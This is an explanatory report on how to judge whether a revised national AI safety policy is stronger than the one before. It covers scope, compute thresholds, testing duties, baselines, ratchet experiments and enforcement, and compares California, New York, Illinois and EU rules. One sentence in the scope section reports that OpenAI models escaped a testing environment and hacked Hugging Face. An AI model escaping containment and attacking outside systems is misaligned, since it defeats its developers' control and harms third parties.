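# Defining when a national AI safety policy counts as stronger than its predecessor

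## Self-set national AI commitments and the parts of a safety policy

A national AI safety policy is the set of rules and promises a government uses to try to limit the harm advanced AI could do. Most recent policies deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and with dangers such as help in building weapons, large-scale hacking, or systems that escape their developers' control. Some policies are laws, while others are pledges that a government makes to its own public or to other governments and can rewrite when it likes.

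Governments rewrite both kinds fairly often. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, a rule that applies only to models built with more than a set amount of computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, recounts that President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and amended it in 2026. After any such change, the new policy may be stronger than the old one, weaker, or neither. This is easy to judge for a plain repeal, but not for an amendment that tightens one part and loosens another. The judgement matters more once governments have promised each other not to weaken their policies.

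### Pledge and review

Pledge and review is a way to build an international agreement among states that will not accept a common rule. Each state writes and submits its own commitment, whereas the parties to an ordinary treaty negotiate one set of obligations that they all carry out. Each state later reports on what it has done, and other states or a panel of experts examine the report. The process then repeats with new commitments. The agreement can bind states to this procedure, with fixed dates for submitting, reporting and renewing, while letting each state decide what to pledge.

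A government gives up little by joining an agreement that lets it set its own commitments, so such agreements attract states that would refuse a common rule. Their weakness is that a state can pledge no more than it already meant to do, and pledge less the next time. A progression norm is meant to prevent this by requiring each successive self-set national commitment to go further than the one before. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change has such a norm, under which each country's new national pledge is to represent a progression beyond its last. Applying the idea to AI is a proposal, and no treaty in force obliges a state to make each AI safety policy stronger than its predecessor.

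Self-set commitments already exist in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field that recommends a treaty, describes many existing initiatives as resting on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. These commitments lack a timetable for renewal, a review, and any rule that each new commitment be stronger than the last.

### Where international talks stand in late 2026

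The most ambitious government-backed proposal comes from Finland and Norway. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a measured level of ability rather than an amount of computation. "Explore" is cautious wording, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The EU still supports the plan. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pledged to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

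That resistance has been steady. At the start of September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that Washington would press the G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Three weeks later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

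China's position is softer. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping, speaking in Shenzhen, called for AI to remain under human control. After a summit in Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

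Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued in Paris on 9 November, is unrelated to the Paris climate agreement. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and sharing information about serious incidents. The declaration does not require states to file a national plan or to follow it with a better one, and neither does the Finnish and Norwegian call.

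For now, the binding rules are national or, in the EU's case, regional. An arrangement that included the United States would probably have to let each government write its own commitments, and it is unclear whether the United States would accept even a review of them.

### Four dimensions of a safety policy

Comparing two policies requires separating them into dimensions, or respects in which they can differ. Four dimensions cover most of an AI safety policy: scope, thresholds, duties and enforcement powers.

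A policy's scope is the set of organisations, systems and stages of a model's life that it covers. It might cover only developers, or also the businesses that use their models. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing that a developer carries out before it releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk, the exemption made it unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case. Removing the exemption would widen the Act's scope even if nothing else in it changed.

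Thresholds are the numbers that determine which developers or models within the general scope fall under a rule. A law might apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or only to services with more than some number of users. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat thresholds as part of scoping. This is strictly correct, but separating the two is useful in practice because the words of a scope clause keep roughly the same meaning, while an unchanged number can stop serving its purpose well as the technology changes. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson and advise policymakers to build in a way to update threshold values and, if necessary, replace the metric.

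Duties are what the policy requires of those it covers. The usual ones are to test a model for dangerous abilities, for example before release, to report serious incidents, and to let an outside party audit the developer's safety work. Duties that share a name can differ a good deal in force, though a checklist could record them as the same. On independent evaluation, the leaders who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's call want "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", whereas the developers who signed in Paris agreed to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

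Enforcement powers are what a public authority can do when a developer does not comply, such as demanding documents, imposing a fine or ordering a model off the market. They also depend on having staff to use them. For example, the AI Office, the European Commission body that took charge of enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to the same reporting in Uuk. Halving or doubling that number would change how much protection the Act gives in practice, even if the law stayed the same.

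### Training compute and why laws count it

Many AI laws and bills set their threshold in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, before anyone uses it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. FLOP measures the total, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

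The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^26, also written 1e26, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A change from 10^25 to 10^26 looks like a small edit but is a tenfold increase. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, can perform 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, the chips would reach 10^25 operations in just under 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days.

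Lawmakers are concerned with what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in because the two tend to rise together. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute, data and model size increase together. The link between compute and practical abilities is less regular. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The usual reply is that many tasks require an exactly right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for them.

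Compute is also easier to administer than a direct measure of danger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test, and a regulator can check it afterwards. Because it is a quantity, it leaves less room for dispute than a phrase like "advanced system". And because training at the frontier costs millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

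Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for a model's abilities. Developers can add abilities after the main training run by training the model further on specialised data or teaching it to use tools, and this takes far less compute than the run itself. There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general knowledge, while the AI Act counts compute from all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including making synthetic training data. Two laws with the same numerical threshold can therefore cover different models, and a government can change which models its law covers by changing only the counting rule. For reasons like these, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny,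 and pairing it with a mechanism for updates.

The main reason for such updates is rising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers raise it by finding better training methods, designing new model architectures, or getting more out of the same data. If efficiency doubles, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train can be matched with 5 × 10^25. A law with its threshold at 10^26 would then not cover the new model, even though that model is as capable as the one the law was written for. An older estimate has efficiency doubling every nine months, which is fast enough to matter within the life of a law. Efficiency gains also let more developers reach a level of capability that only a few could afford before.

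### Four parts and no common unit

Suppose a government revises its policy. It raises the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so fewer models fall under the rules, but it also ends an exemption for testing before release. It requires an outside audit instead of accepting a developer's own safety tests, but the regulator that has to read the audits loses a third of its staff. The minister and the critics both have their facts right when the minister cites the audits and wider scope as progress and the critics cite the higher threshold and staff cuts as a retreat.

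Counting two changes up and two down does not show whether the policy is stronger overall, because the four changes may not be equal in size. There is also no obvious common scale for measuring them. The threshold is in FLOP, a deadline for reporting incidents would be in hours, and a maximum fine would be in euros. The value of an audit depends on how independent the auditor is and how much it gets to see, and nobody has a unit for that. Climate negotiators also disagree about what counts as progress, but many national climate pledges at least contain a figure that converts into tonnes of greenhouse gas. Even the threshold, the most exactly measured of the four items, covers a different set of models each year when the government leaves it unchanged.

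## What "stronger" can mean and what it is measured against

A new AI policy can be stronger than its predecessor in at least five senses: the law may be worded more strictly, it may cover more developers, more inspectors may check on them, less risk may remain, or the government may have made more effort. A policy can become stronger in one sense and weaker in another, so two people can disagree about it simply because each has a different sense in mind.

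### Five senses of "stronger"

A policy's text is stricter when it demands more of those it covers or binds them more firmly, and a policy can do one without the other. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores what governments' policies provide on paper, and it rates the detail of a commitment separately from its legal force. Singapore has published a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through software tools, but compliance is voluntary. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, in full force since September 2025. It lets the government request information and disclose noncompliance, but not fine companies.

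Wider coverage means a policy applies to more developers, models or uses. Coverage can shrink even when the text stays the same. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, defines high-performance AI partly by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. As algorithms become more efficient, equally capable models will need less compute and drop below that threshold.

A policy can also cover many topics weakly. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Eleven jurisdictions had provisions in all four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. No provision outside the EU required a model developer to evaluate its model.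 Counting topics would make many of these policies look much closer to the EU's than they are.

More enforcement in practice means that an authority investigates more and acts more often on what it finds. New York City has a strict law on automated hiring tools but has enforced it poorly. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. In December 2025 the state's comptroller judged its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

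Enforcement can lag behind coverage too. The EU's AI Act covers every sector, but by early 2025, when its first prohibitions took effect, only 3 of the 27 member states had designated both of their national authorities, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

Greater reduction of risk means that the new policy makes serious harm less likely or less severe than the old one did. This is presumably the policy's purpose, but it is the hardest of the five to observe. Risk reduction and enforcement do not always go together. Some New York employers stopped using the hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether hiring became fairer depends on how well human recruiters did in the tools' place.

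Greater effort is measured relative to what a country could do with its money, expertise and power over developers. Schwab and colleagues note that the governments in their study must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. Such a government might spend heavily on a testing institute and barely reduce the world's exposure to AI risk, while the United States could probably reduce it more by placing one modest duty on domestic companies. Prabhakar and colleagues deliberately leave effort out of their score and record a country's economy and computing power only as background.

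Some invented cases separate the remaining pairs.

| Senses that come apart | Case |
|---|---|
| Text and risk reduction | A new law obliges developers to run a safety test that all of them already run. |
| Text and effort | A government copies a strict foreign statute word for word and sets aside no money to apply it. |
| Coverage and risk reduction | An amendment brings in 500 makers of simple chatbots and lets out the one developer whose model could help someone build a weapon. |
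| Coverage and effort | Training runs grow until twice as many developers exceed a fixed compute threshold, while the government does nothing. |
| Enforcement and effort | A rich country hires 20 more inspectors when it could afford 400. A poor one hires 5 and cannot afford a sixth. |

### How climate analysts decide that a target is stronger

Climate analysts face the same ambiguity, but they can often convert a national target into tonnes of greenhouse gas in a given year. A new target that allows fewer tonnes than the old one for the same year is stronger, at least on paper.

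Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that rates governments' climate policies, calculates the emissions a new target allows, excluding forests and other land use, and compares the result with the previous target. It then checks where the country's emissions are heading under existing policies. The *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker* explains that an update does not count as stronger if the gain is marginal, or if current policies would already bring emissions below the new target, since the target then drives no further cuts. Of the 42 updates it assessed between 2022 and the November 2024 climate summit, the project classed only 5 as stronger.

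Checking a new commitment against existing policies is important because those policies may already be enough to meet it. *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies* identifies 11 countries that were already on course to meet their updated pledges when they submitted them. An AI law that made developers' existing safety tests compulsory would fail the same check, because it would not reduce risk on the day it took effect. It might still be worth having, since a company can drop a voluntary test when a competitor gets ahead.

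Climate Action Tracker also rates how good a target is, regardless of earlier targets. One rating compares the target with the emissions the country would have if the world limited warming to 1.5°C at the lowest total cost. The other compares it with the country's fair share of the work, based on responsibility, capability and equality, so this rating comes close to measuring effort. In 2022, Climate Action Tracker rated Brazil's 2030 target "Almost sufficient" on the cost-based rating but "Insufficient" on the fair-share one.

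A limit in tonnes does not fully determine how strong a target is. Climate Action Tracker later cut its cost-based rating of Brazil's 2030 target to "Highly insufficient", although Brazil had not changed its overall limit. It did so because Brazil, in a national climate plan published around March 2026, counted on its land and forests to absorb carbon. That left industry, transport and other sectors free to emit more under the same limit.

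A simpler method needs no common unit. In Climate Watch's *Explore NDCs Methodology*, analysts record whether each part of a pledge is stronger than in the previous submission. Reviewers of AI policy could copy this checklist fairly easily, but it would not show whether a change had any effect, and its only baseline is the previous submission.

### Five baselines and a postponed duty

Brazil's climate pledges also show how much the baseline matters. In 2016 Brazil promised to cut emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, and gave the resulting limit in tonnes. In December 2020 it kept the percentage, dropped the tonnage, and raised its estimate of 2005 emissions. The same 43% now allowed over 400 million tonnes more emissions, according to Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker*, which called this backsliding.

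In 2022 Brazil raised its pledged emissions cut to 50%. Climate Action Tracker's *Brazil* (2022) calculates that this still allowed over 70 million tonnes more emissions than the original pledge. The 2022 pledge was therefore stronger than the 2020 one but weaker than the original, which was the strongest to date. A year later Brazil returned to its original limits, which improved on the 2022 pledge but only matched the strongest.

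For an AI law there are more baselines to choose from. Suppose a parliament passes a law in 2025 that requires outside testing of frontier models from January 2027. In autumn 2026, before any developer has had to comply, it moves the date to January 2028. (The EU postponed several of its duties for high-risk AI systems in 2026.)

The country has lost a year of testing if the baseline is the law as adopted, but nothing if it is the law as already applied, because developers did not have to arrange tests before the change and still don't.

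If the baseline is the government's last pledge to other countries, the answer depends on what it promised. If it promised testing from January 2027, the new date is a year late, but if it promised only to keep a testing law on the books, it has met the pledge. Its strongest past pledge may be a more demanding baseline. If the government promised in 2023 to start testing in January 2026, the new date is two years late, and comparing it with a later, weaker pledge would hide part of that delay.

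The last baseline is what would have happened without the change. Perhaps no qualified auditor would have been ready by January 2027, in which case the year's delay prevented little testing. The delay prevented more if developers had already hired auditors and cancelled the contracts when they heard of it. This comparison comes closest to measuring the effect on risk, but nobody can observe the alternative, and a government that wants a delay has an incentive to claim that little testing would have happened without it.

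Using the law as applied is a worse baseline because it misses changes to rules that haven't taken effect. A parliament could pass strict duties with distant start dates, take the credit, and postpone them each time the date came near, without ever counting as having weakened anything. The United States adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered access to advanced AI chips, and rescinded it before it took effect. Measured against the law as applied, the repeal changed nothing.

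The law as adopted is the better baseline for judging whether a government has gone back on a commitment. Similarly, Prabhakar and colleagues count instruments that a government has adopted but not yet brought into force as part of a country's policy, and they fix a cutoff date for each assessment. Evidence about what would have happened otherwise can help show how serious the loss was, but it should not be used to conclude that there was no loss.

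### How small losses add up

Reviewers will probably forgive small losses, since nobody can measure the strength of a policy precisely. If they also compare each pledge only with the last one, the losses accumulate. Suppose they tolerate a 10% loss in each round, and a government spends €100 million a year on testing frontier models. Five successive cuts of 10% would each pass review, but together they would reduce the budget to about €59 million (0.9^5 of the original).

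A baseline fixed at the strongest past pledge prevents this. The cut to €90 million still passes, but the cut to €81 million fails because reviewers compare it with €100 million. If the government later raises the budget to €120 million, the lowest figure they will accept rises to €108 million. This requires reviewers to know which past pledge was the strongest, which is easy for a budget but harder for a whole policy.

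If the baseline is always the last pledge, a government that breaks the rule once also lowers the standard for its next pledge, even if the tolerance is reduced to zero. The Paris Agreement, for example, requires each pledge to go beyond the country's "then current" one, so Brazil's weak 2020 pledge made its 2022 pledge look like an advance.

### Whether a fixed baseline punishes early ambition

The main objection is that a government that promises a lot at the start is permanently bound by that promise, while one that promises little keeps its freedom, so a sensible government would start low. Companies have behaved this way. Japan once required televisions sold in a future year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best one on sale in a base year, and manufacturers held back efficiency so they could keep selling less efficient sets. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and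 Sturm, 2020) cites this case and also reports an experiment.

In one experiment, 340 participants played in groups of four. In each of five periods, they received 100 units of play money and decided how much to put into a common pot. Contributions made the group better off, but each person earned most by giving little and letting the others pay. Some groups could give any amount in any period, while in others nobody could give less than in the period before.

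On a scale where 0 is the selfish choice and 100 is best for the group, first-period cooperation averaged 49 without the restriction and 11 with it. Over the whole game, the averages were 40 and 22. Gallier and Sturm attribute much of the caution to fear of exploitation, because under the restriction a generous participant could not cut back when others gave little.

This is serious evidence, but it counts against progression norms in general. Under any such norm, a higher pledge today means a higher minimum next time. If the baseline is the last pledge, an ambitious government escapes that higher minimum only if it is later allowed to fall back, which the norm is meant to prevent.

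A ratchet may also reduce cooperation less than the 2020 experiment suggests. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, ran a similar game with 368 participants. The restriction again lowered first-round contributions, from 46.4 to 20.9 units out of 100. By the fifth round, participants under the restriction were giving 35.6 units and the others 11.1. Contributions over the whole game showed no statistically significant difference. The stakes were mostly small, and governments also answer to voters and industries, so the figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be among states. But they do suggest that a ratchet reduces cooperation somewhat early on and increases it later.

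Some changes to the design could reduce the early loss. Participants in the 2024 experiment gave about twice as much when they made five small decisions in each round instead of one large one, with or without the restriction. This favours frequent, modest pledges over a large one every five years. A shared minimum may also help, since it limits how low a cautious government can start. *Collective Minimum Contributions to Counteract the Ratchet Effect in the Voluntary Provision* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) found that a binding minimum made a ratchet more effective, while a non-binding one did not increase cooperation.

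Reviewers can give credit for the level a country has reached as well as for its direction. Climate Action Tracker's main label for 2035 targets depends on whether a country's targets are compatible with 1.5°C, rather than whether they improve on its previous ones. Of the 55 countries it analyses that had submitted a 2035 target, only 2 earned the label. A government that began with a strict AI policy and kept it would do well on this kind of rating, even in a round when it made no progress.

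## Ranking changes in scope, testing duties and enforcement powers

Before judging a whole policy, people have to work out whether each part became stronger or weaker. This is easy for some parts, such as deadlines. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, provided both start from the same event. It is harder for parts that have no number or have a misleading one.

Three recent American state laws show how such changes are worded, but they are not examples of national policy. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, though the main duties in Illinois start a year later. The three laws share many definitions, so their differences are easy to find.

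### When one scope is wider than another

A rule's scope is the set of developers, models or events it covers. A new scope is wider than the old one if it covers everything the old one did and something more (set inclusion). If the old law covers companies A, B and C, a law that covers A, B, C and D is wider. A law that covers A, B, D, E and F is neither wider nor narrower, because it adds three companies but drops C. Counting companies doesn't settle which scope ranks higher, since C may be the developer that most worried people.

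California's frontier AI law, SB 53, appears to cover every developer that New York's does, along with some others. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the state's universities when they do academic research, a public computing consortium, and any model with no connection to New York. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has none of these exceptions.

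There is a snag near the end of SB 53. The law gives way wherever it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and New York's list of exceptions has no such item. A developer with the right contract could be under New York's rule and partly outside California's, in which case strict inclusion fails. Most redrafted laws will probably fail the strict test on some clause like this. It seems reasonable to call California's scope wider and record the exception, as long as the exception is small. (The comparison may not last, because a California department has to review the definitions every year from 2027.)

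New York's own revision is harder to rank. The version the legislature first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A model normally counted as frontier only if its own training had cost more than $100 million. In 2026 the legislature replaced the spending test with the revenue test. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as narrowing the group of large developers. That may be true of today's companies, but it does not follow from the definitions.

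The two versions define large developers differently, and neither group contains the other. A start-up that has spent $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year was a large developer under the first version but is not one under the second. An established firm that earns $2 billion a year and trains a single model past 10^26 operations for $80 million is a large developer only under the second. As computing gets cheaper, more firms will be able to cross 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. The first version also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, but the second has no such clause.

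The start-up still has some duties under the amended act, which requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a short report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the clause on civil penalties for these duties covers only large frontier developers, so the start-up faces no fine under that clause if it fails to do either. Reviewers therefore need to compare scope duty by duty and check whether each penalty covers the same developers as the duty it enforces.

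Set inclusion can also be used to compare the events that a developer must report. New York's first version required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The amended version counts unauthorised access to weights only when it results in death or bodily injury, so most thefts in which nobody is hurt would probably go unreported. But it also lowers the threshold for a disaster from 100 or more people dead or seriously injured to more than 50. Neither set of events contains the other, so set inclusion can't rank them, although the loss looks much larger than the gain. The deadline is 72 hours in both versions, so comparing only deadlines would miss these changes.

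### A ladder of testing duties

Testing duties have no unit, but reviewers can still put many of them in order. A workable ladder has five rungs:

1. The developer publishes a safety policy.
2. It also tests its own models at some point.
3. It tests each model before release.
4. An independent body also tests each model before release.
5. The independent body's result can block the release.

Each rung includes all the duties on the rungs below it, so the comparison again uses set inclusion, this time for duties instead of developers. The ladder ranks the rungs but does not measure the steps between them. The last step is probably the largest, because only the top rung lets someone other than the developer stop a release.

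SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. The law does not specify any test, so it sits on the first rung and reaches the third only if the developer's own framework does. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have ranked higher because it required testing before launch. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53 as having "no rigid testing regime".

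New York weakened the testing duties in the RAISE Act when it amended the law. The first version required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail and keep their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced these requirements with a framework and a report that Morrison Foerster calls identical to California's.

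Duties to report incidents are easier to rank because they come with deadlines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |
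| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which is never later than discovery. All three laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words and cut the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois are therefore stricter on timing, and none of these terms is stricter in California.

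A scale with few levels misses changes like this one. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) grades SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles and finds only partial or vague alignment. California could cut its deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and quite possibly receive the same grades.

### Where the ladder breaks

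Illinois has gone further than the other two states by requiring outside audits. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not match the fourth rung, although the term "independent audit" suggests that it would.

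From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. The auditor reviews documents and internal controls, and the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

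The audit checks the developer's conduct, and the auditor need not test a model. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover but sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A developer that writes a lax framework and follows it faithfully could pass. If a developer fails, the auditor describes the shortcomings and recommends improvements, but has no power to hold back a model.

New York's first version relied on the developer's own tests but prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Illinois rule brings in an outside reviewer, but the reviewer's findings can't stop a release. Illinois therefore has more independent testing, but a bad result had stronger consequences under the New York version. The ladder has a single scale for both, so it can't be used to rank the two rules.

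Testing frequency causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, and one of them has a dangerous ability. Under one law, the developer tests every model itself, and an honest test finds the ability 60% of the time. Under another law, a test by outside experts finds it 90% of the time, but they test only one model a year, chosen at random. The chance of catching the dangerous model is 60% under the first law and 9% under the second.

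The frequent self-tests look far better as long as the developer has no reason to hide a bad result. If it hides five bad results in six, the self-tests protect the public only 10% of the time, about the same as the 9% for the yearly examination. Outside experts may also make the developer more careful with the nine models they do not examine, an effect not included in the 9%. Whether frequent self-testing beats a rare outside test depends on how honest developers are, which cannot be determined from the texts of the two laws.

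Reviewers can compare testing duties on several scales instead of one: who tests, what the tester can see, when and how often the tests happen, and what follows from a failure. A new duty is stricter if it is at least as strict on every scale and stricter on some. If it is stricter on some scales but weaker on others, reviewers should report that the two duties can't be ranked and say which scales conflict. For example, replacing self-testing before every release with independent testing before every release would count as stricter. Replacing monthly self-tests with a yearly independent audit would leave the duties unranked, because the testing would be more independent but less frequent.

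### Why a higher fine can deter less

Enforcement has at least four parts that often change separately: the authority's legal powers, its staff, how the staff use those powers, and the maximum penalty. Newspapers tend to report the maximum penalty, which on its own is a poor guide to the strength of enforcement.

A rough measure of deterrence is the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that a violation leads to it. If the fine is $1 million and the authority catches and fines 10% of violators, breaking the rule costs $100,000 on average. If the government then triples the fine to $3 million but cuts the inspectors' budget, so that the authority catches and fines only 2%, the average cost falls to $60,000. A developer that would have to spend $80,000 on compliance would now save money by breaking the rule, whereas before it saved money by complying. With the fine tripled,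 the authority would have to catch and fine about 3.3% of violators to keep the expected penalty at $100,000.

New York's amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. It also set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, with the power to make rules. The office may well catch more violations, but it would have to catch ten times as many to make up for the lower fines. For example, if 5% of violations would have led to a fine before, 50% must do so now. If the old rate would have been above 10%, better detection could not fully make up for the lower fines, because the new rate cannot exceed 100%.

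Illinois kept New York's lower fines, but its audits and whistleblower protections should raise the chance of detection. California is weaker on detection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. That suggests a low detection rate, though nobody can count undiscovered violations, and the percentages above are invented.

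The calculation also assumes that courts impose the maximum fine, whereas all three laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation. And it leaves out other consequences, such as bad publicity and lost customers, which probably worry large developers more than the fine. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer, and it is negligible for the biggest companies. A higher chance of detection would still help if developers mainly fear bad publicity, since a violation that nobody discovers brings none.

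Even maximum penalties are hard to compare when they take different forms. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that fine has an expected cost of €600,000, well above the $100,000 in the example.

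When one rule sets fines by the day, which rule has the higher maximum fine can depend on how long a violation lasts. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports on a bill from two US senators that would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The maximum fine would reach California's limit after four days and about $91 million after a year. But for a violation that ends the same day, California's limit is four times as high. Reviewers could compare the two rules by calculating the maximum fine under each for the same few cases, such as an incident report that a company of a given size files a month late.

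### The EU's powers and the people who use them

In the European Union, enforcement powers over AI developers grew while the duties stayed the same. The AI Act's obligations on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year, the expected EU fine for breaking the model rules was close to zero, apart from any risk that the Commission would later punish a violation that was still going on.

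Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company simply for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, notes. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, a statement quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. (The 2026 amendment of the Act gave the AI Office some further powers.)

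None of the three state laws gives an authority a comparable power to inspect a model or withdraw it from the market. A government's legal powers form a set, so they can also be compared by inclusion. The EU kept the powers it had and added others, so its legal powers are stronger than they were before August.

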